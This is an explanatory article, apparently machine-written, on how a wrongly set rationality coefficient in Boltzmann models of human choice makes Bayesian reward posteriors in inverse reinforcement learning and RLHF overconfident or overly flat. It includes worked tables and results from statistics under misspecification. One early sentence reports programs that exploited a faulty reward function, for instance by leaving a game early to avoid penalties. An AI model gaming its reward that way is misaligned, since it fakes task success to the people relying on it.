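# Overconfident and overly flat reward posteriors from a wrongly set rationality coefficient

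## Learning rewards from choices, and the number that says how reliable they are

In statistical models of human choice, the rationality coefficient β sets how much more likely a person is to choose a better option than a worse one. Systems that learn people's preferences from their choices need a value for β, because a choice is evidence of a preference only to the extent that people choose what they prefer. If the designers set β too high, a few choices leave the system almost certain about what the person wants, even when some of those choices were mistakes. If they set it too low, the system remains unsure after the person has given ample evidence.

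### Reward functions and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the numbers along a whole course of action (a trajectory) add up to that trajectory's total reward. Writing a reward function by hand is difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and cars in city traffic as examples where no rule is obvious. It also cites programs that scored well on a faulty reward function without doing the task, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid negative rewards.

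In reward learning, a program infers the reward function from what people do, instead of the designers specifying it. In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories, or two answers from a language model, and picks the one they prefer. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the program searches for a reward function that would explain what they did. Learning from demonstrations in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

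Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that both kinds of feedback, and many others, can be described as the person making a roughly reward-maximising choice from a set of options. The set is explicit for a comparison, because the person sees both options, but implicit for a demonstration, where it consists of every trajectory the person could have performed. Even switching a robot off counts as a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. With an implicit set, the designers don't have to show the person every option, but if they guess the set wrongly, the inferred reward will be less accurate.

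### The Boltzmann choice model

People do not always pick the best option, so the learner needs a formula for how often they miss it. The standard one is the Boltzmann choice model. If r is a reward function and c is one option in a set, the probability that the person picks c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight. With two options, A and B, the formula depends only on the reward gap, which is the reward of A minus the reward of B:

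P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-β × gap))

At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, whatever the gap. As β grows towards infinity, the person picks the better option every time. For a gap of 1, the formula gives these values:

| β | Probability of picking the better option | Wrong answers expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 450 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 269 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 |

The version for pairs is also called the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Chess ratings use the same idea. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

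In a demonstration, a person makes a choice at every step, and the value of a step depends partly on what it leads to. Many methods therefore replace the reward of an option with its Q-value, the total reward expected from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from the modest assumption that people, on average, get within some margin of the best available reward. Many patterns of choice satisfy this assumption, and they select the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Choosing the most spread-out pattern avoids any further assumption about the person, and a wider margin gives a lower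 β. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another derivation, common in economics, in which a person perceives the value of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the same formula results. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the formula is also popular because it is mathematically easy to work with.

The coefficient β and the reward gap appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. A value such as β = 5 therefore has meaning only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. If the gap between two options is set to 1, β = 5 means that the person picks the worse option about seven times in a thousand. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which concerns fitting language models to individual users, fixes the scale by requiring the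 weights in the reward function to add up to one. Sufficiently varied choices can then determine both the weights and the noise.

### From choices to a distribution over rewards

A learner could report only the reward function that best fits the choices. According to Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, large applications of inverse reinforcement learning have mostly worked this way, including route planning in Google Maps and self-driving cars. They give two reasons for wanting more than a single guess. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations the learner has. Real sets of demonstrations are also small, which adds uncertainty. Jeon and colleagues give a simple example in which a person compares two paths across a room, one of them over a rug. Both paths end at the goal, so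 the person's choice is evidence about how they value the rug but not about how much they value reaching the goal.

The alternative is to keep a probability for every candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach for demonstrations in 2007, and it works for comparisons in the same way. The learner begins with a prior, which is its probability for each reward function before any feedback, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

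P(r | choice) = P(choice | r) × P(r) / P(choice)

The Boltzmann model gives the term P(choice | r), which depends on β. P(choice) is the same for every reward function and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the reward posterior, the learner's probability distribution over reward functions after seeing the feedback.

In the simplest case, there are two reward functions that start out equally likely. Under one, A is better than B by 1, and under the other, B is better than A by 1. The person picks A. With β = 1, that choice has a probability of 73.1% under the reward function that favours A and 26.9% under the one that favours B. Because the two reward functions started out equally likely, their posterior probabilities are also 73.1% and 26.9%, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.84.

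A planner can use the posterior to choose actions that turn out tolerably under every reward function that is still plausible. The learner can use it to ask the next question where its uncertainty is greatest, or to stop asking once little uncertainty remains. All of these uses require the posterior to be about as wide as the evidence warrants, and that depends on β.

The true coefficient, β\*, describes the person, and the assumed coefficient, β̂, is the value the designers put into the formula. Bayes' rule contains no step that compares them. When β̂ is higher than β\*, the posterior tends to be overconfident, meaning that it gives the rewards it favours a higher probability than the rate at which they turn out to be correct. When β̂ is lower than β\*, the posterior is overly flat, meaning that it is more spread out than the evidence justifies.

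### Where the value comes from, and how papers write it

Few researchers measure β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that some earlier papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. Others pick a fixed number, often by rule of thumb, and use it for every kind of feedback.

The influential paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues, in which a program learned tasks from people's comparisons of short clips, leaves the coefficient out of its choice formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the assumption explicit when it derives the usual reward model for comparisons from a more general one. The derivation works only if the scale of the random noise equals 1, which the proof lists as an assumption.

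Some recent work still uses a single β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses a single symbol β in its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching the robot off. Horter, Markham and colleagues write in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) that work on language models still typically treats β as one constant for all annotators and comparisons. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used in much of the training of chat models.) Ghosal and colleagues object that the kinds of feedback differ in difficulty. Steering a robot arm through a task with an awkward controller is harder than saying which of two recordings looks better, so the same person may well need a lower β for the demonstration than for the comparison.

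In simulations, researchers can choose how the simulated person answers as well as the model that learns from those answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tuned β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the reward function. If the rewards of the two options always differed by 1, this would take a β of about 2.9. This is a sensible way to build a test, but the resulting β doesn't describe a real person.

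Notation for the coefficient varies enough to cause mistakes. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) writes it as α and calls it a rationality factor. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes it as c and defines it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose the best action, a definition that fits β̂ better than β\*. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) writes it as η and calls it the inverse temperature.

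Other papers use the temperature, 1/β, so a high number means noisy choices. *The Missing Coefficients* writes the temperature as τ and uses β for the reward weights divided by τ. *Showing versus Doing*, on teaching by demonstration, divides by λ and calls it an inverse temperature, but choice in its formula becomes perfect as λ approaches zero, so λ is an ordinary temperature. The safe check is whether choice is random when the number is zero. If it is, the number works like β.

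### A wrong coefficient and a wrong model

Suppose a person chooses as the Boltzmann model describes, with β\* = 1, but the designers have set β̂ = 5. The form of the model is right, so changing β̂ to 1 removes the error entirely.

Systematic mistakes are a different problem, which Horter and colleagues illustrate with the Linda problem, an experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People read a description of an outspoken woman with a history of political activism and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second answer, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Their choices aren't random, since people lean the same way when asked again or asked in a crowd.

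No β of zero or more can reproduce that pattern, because the formula then gives the better option a probability of at least 50%. Horter and colleagues built training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The non-negative β that fits such data best is 0, which discards the answers altogether. A negative β would match the data, but it would also imply that the person prefers the worse option on every other question. More data makes the problem worse, because a shared bias adds up over many answers, whereas random slips tend to cancel out.

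A person's choices can be biased without being noisy. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes the case of a myopic person, who gives too little weight to later rewards. This person might always choose a small nearby reward over a large distant one, and a learner with a high β̂ would conclude very confidently that they care little for the distant one. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a review of the field, records the objection that noise models are unsuitable because human departures from rationality are systematic. It also reports a comparison in which models with built-in cognitive biases performed significantly better than Boltzmann models.

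A model can also have the wrong form when mistakes are purely random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some errors however obvious the right answer is. Under that assumption, at least one answer in twenty is wrong at any gap. The plain Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts about one wrong answer in 22,000 at a gap of 10. If people behave this way, no single β fits both small and large gaps.

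In all these cases the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of it matches how the person really chooses. Strictly, such a person has no β\*, but the designers still have to supply a β̂. How much harm this does is an empirical question. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Skalse and Abate (2023), which found that the Boltzmann model tolerates a fair range of specific mismatches, whereas a model of people as perfect choosers tolerates none. Ghosal and colleagues also report that a well-chosen coefficient improves reward learning from biased people, so choosing β̂ well can help in practice even when no value of it makes the model exactly right.

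Researchers choose β̂ in three main ways. Many keep a fixed default, usually 1. Others assume that people are less reliable than they seem, which Ghosal and colleagues advise when no accurate estimate is available. Where data permit, they prefer to estimate β̂ separately for each kind of feedback.

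## How the assumed coefficient sets the width of the posterior

Researchers disagree about which β̂ to use but agree about its effect, which follows from Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula. β̂ determines how much each answer counts, and it usually has much less influence on which reward the answers favour.

### Counting answers in the two-reward example

In the two-reward example, the first reward favours A by 1 and the second favours B by 1. By the Boltzmann formula, a choice of A is exp(β̂) times as probable under the first reward as under the second. The odds on the first reward were even, so after that choice they are exp(β̂) to 1, and the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) have risen from 0 to β̂. A choice of B lowers the log odds by the same amount. After a series of answers, only the lead matters, which is the number of As minus the number of Bs. With a lead of k, the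 odds are

exp(β̂ × k) to 1

After one answer, the favoured reward is the same whatever the value of β̂, and with β\* = 1 it is right 73.1% of the time. Only the learner's belief in it differs, and the same holds for longer leads:

| Lead | Belief with β̂ = 5 | Belief with β̂ = 1 | Belief with β̂ = 0.2 | How often the favoured reward is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 73.1% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
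| 2 | 99.995% | 88.1% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 99.99997% | 95.3% | 64.6% | 95.3% |
| 5 | over 99.99999% | 99.3% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

Using β̂ = 5 for a person with β\* = 1 has the same effect as writing down every answer five times and treating the copies as independent. With β̂ = 0.2, five answers count as one. A learner with β̂ = 5 reaches 99.3% at a lead of 1, while one with β̂ = 0.2 needs a lead of 25.

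Because the posterior depends only on the difference between the number of As and Bs, a record of 51 As and 50 Bs produces the same posterior as a single A. With β̂ = 5, both give the first reward a probability of 99.3%. The near-even split suggests that the person was guessing, but a learner with a fixed β̂ cannot take this into account.

With β\* = 1, the lead of the correct reward grows by 0.46 per answer on average, so the odds in its favour grow roughly exponentially. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) prove a similar result for investors. Their method starts with equal probabilities on a finite list of possible attitudes to risk, and the investor repeatedly chooses between two portfolios. Even when the choices are noisy, the method converges on the right attitude at a rate close to exponential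 in the number of questions.

In the two-reward example, the learner eventually settles on the right reward for any β̂ above zero. A wrong value does harm before then, while the learner is acting on a belief that is too strong or too weak. After about 20 answers the lead is typically around 9, which justifies 99.99% confidence in the right reward, but a learner with β̂ = 0.2 is only about 86% confident.

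### Very large values turn answers into hard constraints

As β̂ goes to infinity, the learner assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so Bayes' rule gives zero probability to every reward under which the choice was suboptimal. The remaining rewards keep their prior proportions, as Ghosal and colleagues show, except that a reward under which several options tie for best loses some weight.

Even in this limit, a single answer does not reduce the posterior to a point. Ghosal and colleagues use 1,000 candidate rewards in their simulations. If all of them are equally likely and half agree with the answer to a comparison, the 500 that remain are still equally likely, and the entropy falls from 9.97 bits to 8.97. A learner's expected gain from a question with two possible answers is never more than one bit.

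The deleted candidates may include the true reward. A person with β\* = 1 who answers five questions, each with a gap of 1, gets all five right only 21% of the time. In the other 79% of cases, at least one wrong answer deletes the true reward, and no later answer can restore it. If the only candidates are the two in the running example, one answer of A and one of B delete both, leaving the posterior undefined.

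A finite β̂ never deletes a reward completely. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, use a formula that makes the effect of a large value easy to see. For any reward, the negative log probability of an answer is a penalty with two parts:

penalty = β̂ × shortfall + log(1 + exp(-β̂ × size of gap))

The log-likelihood of a person's choice between two options under a candidate reward is −β̂ times the shortfall, minus a second term. The shortfall is how much worse the chosen option was under that reward, or zero if it was the better one. The second term doesn't depend on which option the person chose, and it shrinks as β̂ grows. With a large β̂, the learner therefore favours the rewards with the smallest total shortfall. If β̂ = 5 and the person chooses an option that is worse by 1 under the true reward, the odds of the true reward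 fall by a factor of 148 against a rival reward under which that option is better by 1. If both gaps are 3, the factor is about 3.3 million, yet a person with β\* = 1 makes a mistake at that gap about once in 21 questions.

In the two-reward example, one correct answer cancels one slip. With many candidate rewards, the error can last much longer, because later questions may not distinguish the true reward from the candidates that the slip made more probable.

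### Learning the direction of a reward with many features

Most methods consider far more than two rewards. A common choice is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d features of the trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles. Let w be the vector of weights, scaled to length 1 so that the learner only has to find its direction. If the learner could also change the length of w, it might compensate for a wrong β̂ by rescaling the reward.

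In each comparison, let x be the features of the first option minus those of the second. The reward gap is then w·x, the sum of each weight times its feature difference. Suppose the feature differences are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let y be +1 if the person picks the first option and -1 if they pick the second. The log probability of the answer is

log P(y | w) = β̂ × y × (w·x) / 2 - log(2 cosh(β̂ × (w·x) / 2))

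where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The second term does not involve the answer. Its average is also the same for every w, because w·x has a standard normal distribution whatever direction w points in. On average, only the first term helps the learner tell one direction from another.

That term depends on the average of y × x. The person's answers follow the true weights w\*, so feature differences at right angles to w\* have no effect on them and average out to zero. What remains is 2c × w\*, where

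c = E[σ(β\*u)u], with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(-t)) and u standard normal

and E stands for the average over u. After n comparisons, the average log probability of the answers is therefore a constant plus n × β̂ × c × cos(angle), where the angle is the one between w and w\*. For small angles, the cosine is about 1 minus half the squared angle. With a uniform prior and plenty of answers, the posterior for the angle is close to a normal curve with

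precision ≈ n × β̂ × c

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so the posterior variance falls in proportion to 1/β̂.

Hsu and Mazumdar prove that when the learner uses the right coefficient, the average loss in log probability from using the wrong direction is β × (1 - cos(angle)) × E[σ(βu)u]. The first β comes from the learner's formula, and the β inside the average comes from the person's behaviour. If the learner assumes β̂ but the person's coefficient is β\*, the loss becomes β̂ × (1 - cos(angle)) × E[σ(β\*u)u].

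The precision describes how certain the learner is. How far its best guess actually lies from the truth is a separate question. After many comparisons, the variance of the error in the most probable direction is about

m / (n × c²)

where m is the mean squared difference between the answer, coded as 1 or 0, and the probability that the formula with β̂ gives it under the true reward. A larger β̂ makes each answer pull harder on the estimate, but it also makes the combined weight of the other answers resist that pull more strongly. The two effects cancel, which leaves β̂ with an influence only through m.

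For a person with β\* = 1, c is about 0.207. If the reward has two features, its direction is a single angle, and 1,000 comparisons give these approximate results:

| β̂ | Standard deviation of the posterior | Standard deviation of the actual error | How often a 95% interval contains the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8° | 4.5° | 56% |
| 1 | 4.0° | 4.0° | 95% |
| 0.2 | 8.9° | 4.2° | over 99.99% |

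Between β̂ = 0.2 and β̂ = 5, the width of the posterior changes by a factor of five, but the actual error of the estimate changes by only about 6%. The error rises to only about 10% above its minimum as β̂ approaches zero, and about 25% above it as β̂ approaches infinity. With more than two features, the same figures apply to the error in each direction perpendicular to w\*.

Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, explain why the estimate depends so little on β̂. They studied how to recover a hidden list of numbers from yes-or-no measurements, which is the same problem as learning w from comparisons. Their method picks the w that maximises the sum of y × (w·x). It contains no coefficient and works even if the formula linking gaps to choices is unknown, provided that larger gaps in favour of an option go with more choices of it on average.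 As β̂ approaches zero, the most probable direction in the Boltzmann model approaches the direction their method picks.

Both their guarantee and the derivation here rely on the measurements being normally distributed. If one feature varies much more than the others across the questions, the average of the second term in the log probability depends on w, and a wrong β̂ can shift the estimate as well as change the width. If β̂ is too high, the formula predicts fewer mistakes than the person makes. The learner can partly compensate by giving more weight to features that vary little, which makes the gaps smaller. If β̂ is too low, the estimate shifts the other way.

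The small effect on accuracy also depends on the person being fairly noisy. If β\* = 10, setting β̂ close to zero makes the error about two and a half times as large as it needs to be. Hsu and Mazumdar find the same pattern in the number of comparisons required. Once β\* is above about 1, the number required by Plan and Vershynin's method stops falling as the person becomes more reliable, while the number required by the best possible method keeps falling. A very low β̂ therefore wastes some of the information that a reliable person provides.

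### Why contradictory answers do not correct the error

When the assumed rationality coefficient β̂ is too high, the person's answers contradict each other more often than the learner's model predicts. These extra contradictions may not widen the posterior enough to correct the mistake.

In ordinary Bayesian linear regression, the observed answers have no effect on the width of the posterior. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for a model in which each observation is a number with normally distributed noise. The width depends only on the prior, the questions and the assumed noise variance, so a researcher could calculate it before collecting any data.

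With comparisons, the posterior's width can partly correct for a wrong β̂, because c depends on how the person behaves. For a learner with β̂ = 5, c is 0.376 when the person's β\* is 5 and 0.207 when it is 1. The lower c makes the posterior variance about 1.8 times as large, but the variance would have to be more than 11 times as large to match the actual error.

With few answers, contradictions may not appear. Hsu and Mazumdar note that linear rules with d features have a VC dimension of d, a measure of how many arbitrary answers such rules can fit. In the normal setting here, this means that for any set of d answers, even if every answer is wrong, some w fits them all perfectly. Suppose a reward has ten features and a person with β\* = 1 answers ten questions. On average, about a third of such answers are wrong, and all ten are correct only about 2% of the time. A learner that treats answers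 as hard constraints will still find a region of rewards that explains all ten. That region almost always excludes the true reward, and the answers contain no contradiction from which to detect the error.

### Posteriors under a wrong model in general statistics

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades without reference to people's preferences, starting from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Under this theorem, if the model is right and reasonably smooth, the posterior after many observations is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. Its width matches the estimate's typical error, so a region with 95% of the posterior probability contains the truth about 95% of the time.

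Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set he calls the asymptotic carrier, even if the model is wrong. The set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but otherwise it may contain several points, and the posterior need not settle on any of them.

The two-reward example behaves like this if the person answers at random (β\* = 0). Neither reward describes the answers better, so the lead moves up and down by chance. After 100 answers, the record is tied only about 8% of the time. Otherwise, a learner with β̂ = 5 is at least 99.995% sure of one of the rewards, and chance determines which one. If the lead later changes sign, the learner becomes almost certain of the other reward.

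According to a later paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), when there is a single best answer the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average difference between an observation's log probability under the true distribution and under the candidate, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. In the linear example with normal feature differences, the true direction has the smallest divergence for every positive β̂, so the posterior stays centred on that direction even if β̂ is wrong.

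This can fail if the candidate rewards disagree about the size of a gap. Suppose A is truly better than B by 1, and the only rival reward makes A better by 0.2. A person with β\* = 1 picks A 73.1% of the time. With β̂ = 5, the formula predicts 99.3% under the true reward and 73.1% under the rival, so the rival matches the person's behaviour exactly. After ten answers, the average log odds correspond to about 2,200 to 1 in the rival's favour, and more data makes the learner surer of this wrong reward.

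Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the width. They showed that the posterior is still approximately normal under a wrong model, given suitable conditions, but its variance no longer matches the variance of the estimate. For n observations and one unknown number, the two are

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (n × V)

actual variance of the estimate ≈ J / (n × V²)

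V measures how sharply the average log probability falls on either side of its peak. J measures how much the slope of the log probability at the peak varies from one observation to the next. The second expression is the sandwich formula for a single parameter. If the model is right, J equals V and the two variances are equal. In the linear example, V is β̂ × c and J is β̂² × m, which gives the two variances used in the table.

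Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example close to the problem of a wrong β̂. A statistician estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is different. The posterior is centred correctly, but its width is the one appropriate to a variance of 1, whatever the data. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. If it is well below 1, the interval contains the true mean almost always and is needlessly wide. They point out that the coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) extends the result to models with several layers of unknowns and also finds that the posterior can be overconfident or too cautious, depending on the true distribution.

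Some statisticians deal with a wrong model by raising the likelihood to a power called the learning rate. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares ways of choosing it. In the two-reward example, β̂ is exactly such a power, so replacing β̂ = 1 with β̂ = 5 multiplies the log odds by five, as raising the likelihood to the fifth power would. In more complex problems the match is only approximate, because β̂ also changes the shape of the likelihood.

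### When a higher coefficient does not narrow the posterior

A higher β̂ does not always make the learner more certain. Ghosal and colleagues state as a proposition that it does, but their proof covers only β̂ = 0 and the limit as β̂ grows without bound. There are exceptions between those extremes, and sometimes even in the limit.

If the person has picked A ten times and B ten times, the lead is zero, so each reward in the two-reward example has a probability of 50% for every finite β̂. Raising β̂ from 0.2 to 5 doesn't change this posterior, but it makes the next answer shift it far more.

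A surprising answer can widen the posterior. Suppose the learner starts with a 90% belief in the first reward, perhaps from earlier information of another kind, and the person then picks B:

| β̂ | Belief in the first reward after the answer | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 0.78 |
| 2.2 | about 50% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.32 |

As β̂ rises to about 2.2, the learner becomes less certain because the answer cancels more of the prior. Above that value, the answer outweighs the prior, and the learner becomes more certain of the other reward as β̂ rises. The posterior's entropy falls below the prior's only when β̂ exceeds about 4.4. If the first reward was the true one, a single mistaken answer has led the learner with β̂ = 5 to replace a correct belief with a confident but wrong one.

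The last exception arises even with equal priors and a single answer. Suppose A is better than B by 2 under one reward and by 1 under another, and the person picks A. Both rewards predict that choice, so the learner gets only a little information about the size of the gap from the answer. Its belief in the larger gap is 52.1% with β̂ = 0.2, 54.6% with β̂ = 1, and 50.2% with β̂ = 5. The belief is lower at β̂ = 5 because a learner that assumes almost no mistakes expects people to pick A under either reward. It can learn the size of a gap only from how often people make mistakes, so a β̂ that is too high can leave it less certain about how much people care while making it more certain about which option they prefer.

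## The case for a fixed default

The case for setting β̂ = 1 rather than estimating it starts with the fact that choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. However many answers we collect, we cannot distinguish a person with a coefficient of 1 from one with a coefficient of 5 whose reward gaps are all a fifth as large.

On this view, choosing β̂ means choosing a unit for reward, as one might choose metres or feet for length. With β̂ = 1, a reward gap is the log odds that the person picks the better option. Chess ratings use a smaller unit. A lead of 400 Elo points stands for odds of 10 to 1, so the coefficient is about 0.0058, but that doesn't mean chess results are almost random.

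### How the scale of the reward absorbs the error

Suppose the learner may give its rewards any scale. After many answers, it settles on gaps that reproduce the person's choice rates, so β̂ times the inferred gap equals β\* times the true gap:

inferred gap = (β\*/β̂) × true gap

Take three options with true rewards of 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and a person with β\* = 1. The person picks A over B 88.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% and A over C 95.3%. From these rates, with the reward of C set to 0, the learner infers:

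| β̂ | A | B | C | Even chance of A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The ranking is the same in every row, including the place of the gamble between A and B. A planner that maximises expected reward therefore makes the same decisions with all three values of β̂ and has zero regret each time.

A free scale can also remove the errors in the posterior's width. If the prior favours no scale over any other, neither the posterior for β̂ × r nor the learner's belief that A is better than B depends on β̂.

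In the two-reward example, a learner with β̂ = 5 is 99.3% sure of the first reward after 51 As and 50 Bs, partly because neither candidate has a small gap between A and B. Suppose the designers add two more candidates, one that favours A by 0.2 and one that favours B by 0.2, and start all four at 25%. The near-even record then practically rules out the original two, which have gaps of 1, and the learner's belief that A is better falls to 73.1%. A learner with β̂ = 1 would have reached the same belief with only the original two candidates.

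### What Skalse and Abate prove about a wrong coefficient

Skalse and Abate (2022), whose theoretical analysis Kaufmann and colleagues cite, make this argument precise for behaviour over many steps. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they consider a learner that assumes one rule for how rewards produce behaviour while the person follows another. The learner infers a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under its own rule. Skalse and Abate ask when that reward ranks all policies (rules that give the probability of each action in each situation) in the same order as the true reward.

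They first prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by a positive constant
- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back on leaving
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward

Replacing β\* with β̂ only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model with any positive β̂ therefore recovers the right ranking of policies from a Boltzmann person with any positive β\*. According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong β̂ is the only kind of error in the model of the person that always preserves the full ranking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and notes that every policy giving each action some probability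 is the Boltzmann policy of some reward. The learner can therefore always find a reward that fits.

If the system needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model works for a much wider range of human behavior. The person's mistakes may follow any pattern, as long as the best actions in every situation are the ones they take most often.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that inferred rewards can be far more sensitive to errors in other settings than to a wrong β. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. A wrong β gives a distance of 0. A tiny error in either the discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, or the model of how actions change the environment can give a distance of 0.5, at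 which the two rewards are nearly unrelated. These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and restricting the rewards may rule some of them out. Still, the results give designers with limited time a reason to leave β̂ at its default and check the other two settings.

The guarantee for β assumes unlimited data. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying finite data more rigorously. They give a reason for caution in their 2024 paper, where they prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For example, a person who slightly prefers A might pick it 50.1% of the time, and one who slightly prefers B might pick A 49.9% of the time. A small sampling error is enough to confuse the two, and changing β̂ does not help.

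### Two results from 2026

Villin and colleagues treat a wrong coefficient as a rescaled reward too, but they find a loss that more data does not remove. Their learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The main theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's coefficient, and an appendix drops this assumption. An expert with coefficient β\* then looks to the learner like one with coefficient β̂ whose reward is β\*/β̂ times the true reward. The resulting loss is at most

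(β\*/β̂ - 1)² × curvature

where the curvature measures how sensitive the best policy is to changes in the reward. A mismatch of 10% gives a factor of 0.01, and one of 20% gives 0.04.

The loss arises because Villin and colleagues measure performance as reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, and β̂ sets the size of the bonus. Rescaling the reward changes its weight relative to the bonus, so the learned policy is too random or not random enough. A planner that took the best action under the learned reward would lose nothing.

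The bound has three conditions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the rescaled weights must stay within a length limit that the learner assumes. The distance between the true and the rescaled weights must also be at most 1/R, where

R = β̂ × (largest feature length) × H × (H + 1)

and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. In the paper's experiments, β̂ is 20, H is 100 and the length limit for features is 1, so R is 202,000. If the demonstrations can identify all the weights and their length is 1, the bound covers mismatches of up to about 0.0005%.

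Outside this range, the formula can badly understate the loss. For a single choice between two options with a gap of 1, where β\* = 1 and β̂ = 5, it gives a loss of 0.021, but the actual loss is 0.154. The learned policy copies the person's mistakes and picks the better option only 73.1% of the time, when 99.3% would be best by the learner's own measure.

The convergence result of Liu and colleagues for investors favours the default more directly. A learning rate takes the place of β̂ in their method, which treats every gap between two portfolios as 1. The posterior converges on the right candidate attitude to risk for any positive learning rate, under these conditions:

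- The right candidate is on a finite list.
- No candidate rates the two portfolios in a question as equal.
- The investor picks the preferred portfolio with a probability that never falls below some fixed value above 50%.
- The method sometimes picks two candidates at random and asks the question that best separates them.

The reason is the same as in the two-reward example, where β̂ only multiplies the lead. Here the lead is how many more answers one candidate predicted correctly than another, so the candidate with the most correct predictions leads at any learning rate. The method usually selects the question that best separates the two leading candidates, so the learning rate doesn't affect that choice either.

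The proven bound is very loose. It becomes informative only after more than ten trillion questions, assuming the 19 candidates in the paper's experiments, random exploration in 1% of rounds and an investor who is right 55% of the time. The simulations are better evidence of how the method performs in practice. With a learning rate of 0.2, it could provisionally identify the simulated investor's attitude within 100 questions, both for a fairly noisy investor (β\* = 0.7) and for a reliable one (β\* = 8).

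Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn that too high a learning rate can make the posterior overconfident, while too low a rate can make it slow to change. They suggest a rate of about 0.2, the log odds for an investor who makes the preferred choice only 55% of the time, which is well below the usual default of 1.

### Rewards with a fixed length

Many methods fix the length of the weight vector w at 1, so the learner cannot rescale the reward to compensate for a wrong β̂. Skalse and Abate's guarantee then does not apply, because it requires a permitted reward that reproduces the person's behaviour.

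The learner can still find the right direction. The previous section showed this for normally distributed feature differences, but the same argument works whenever the feature difference x is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length.

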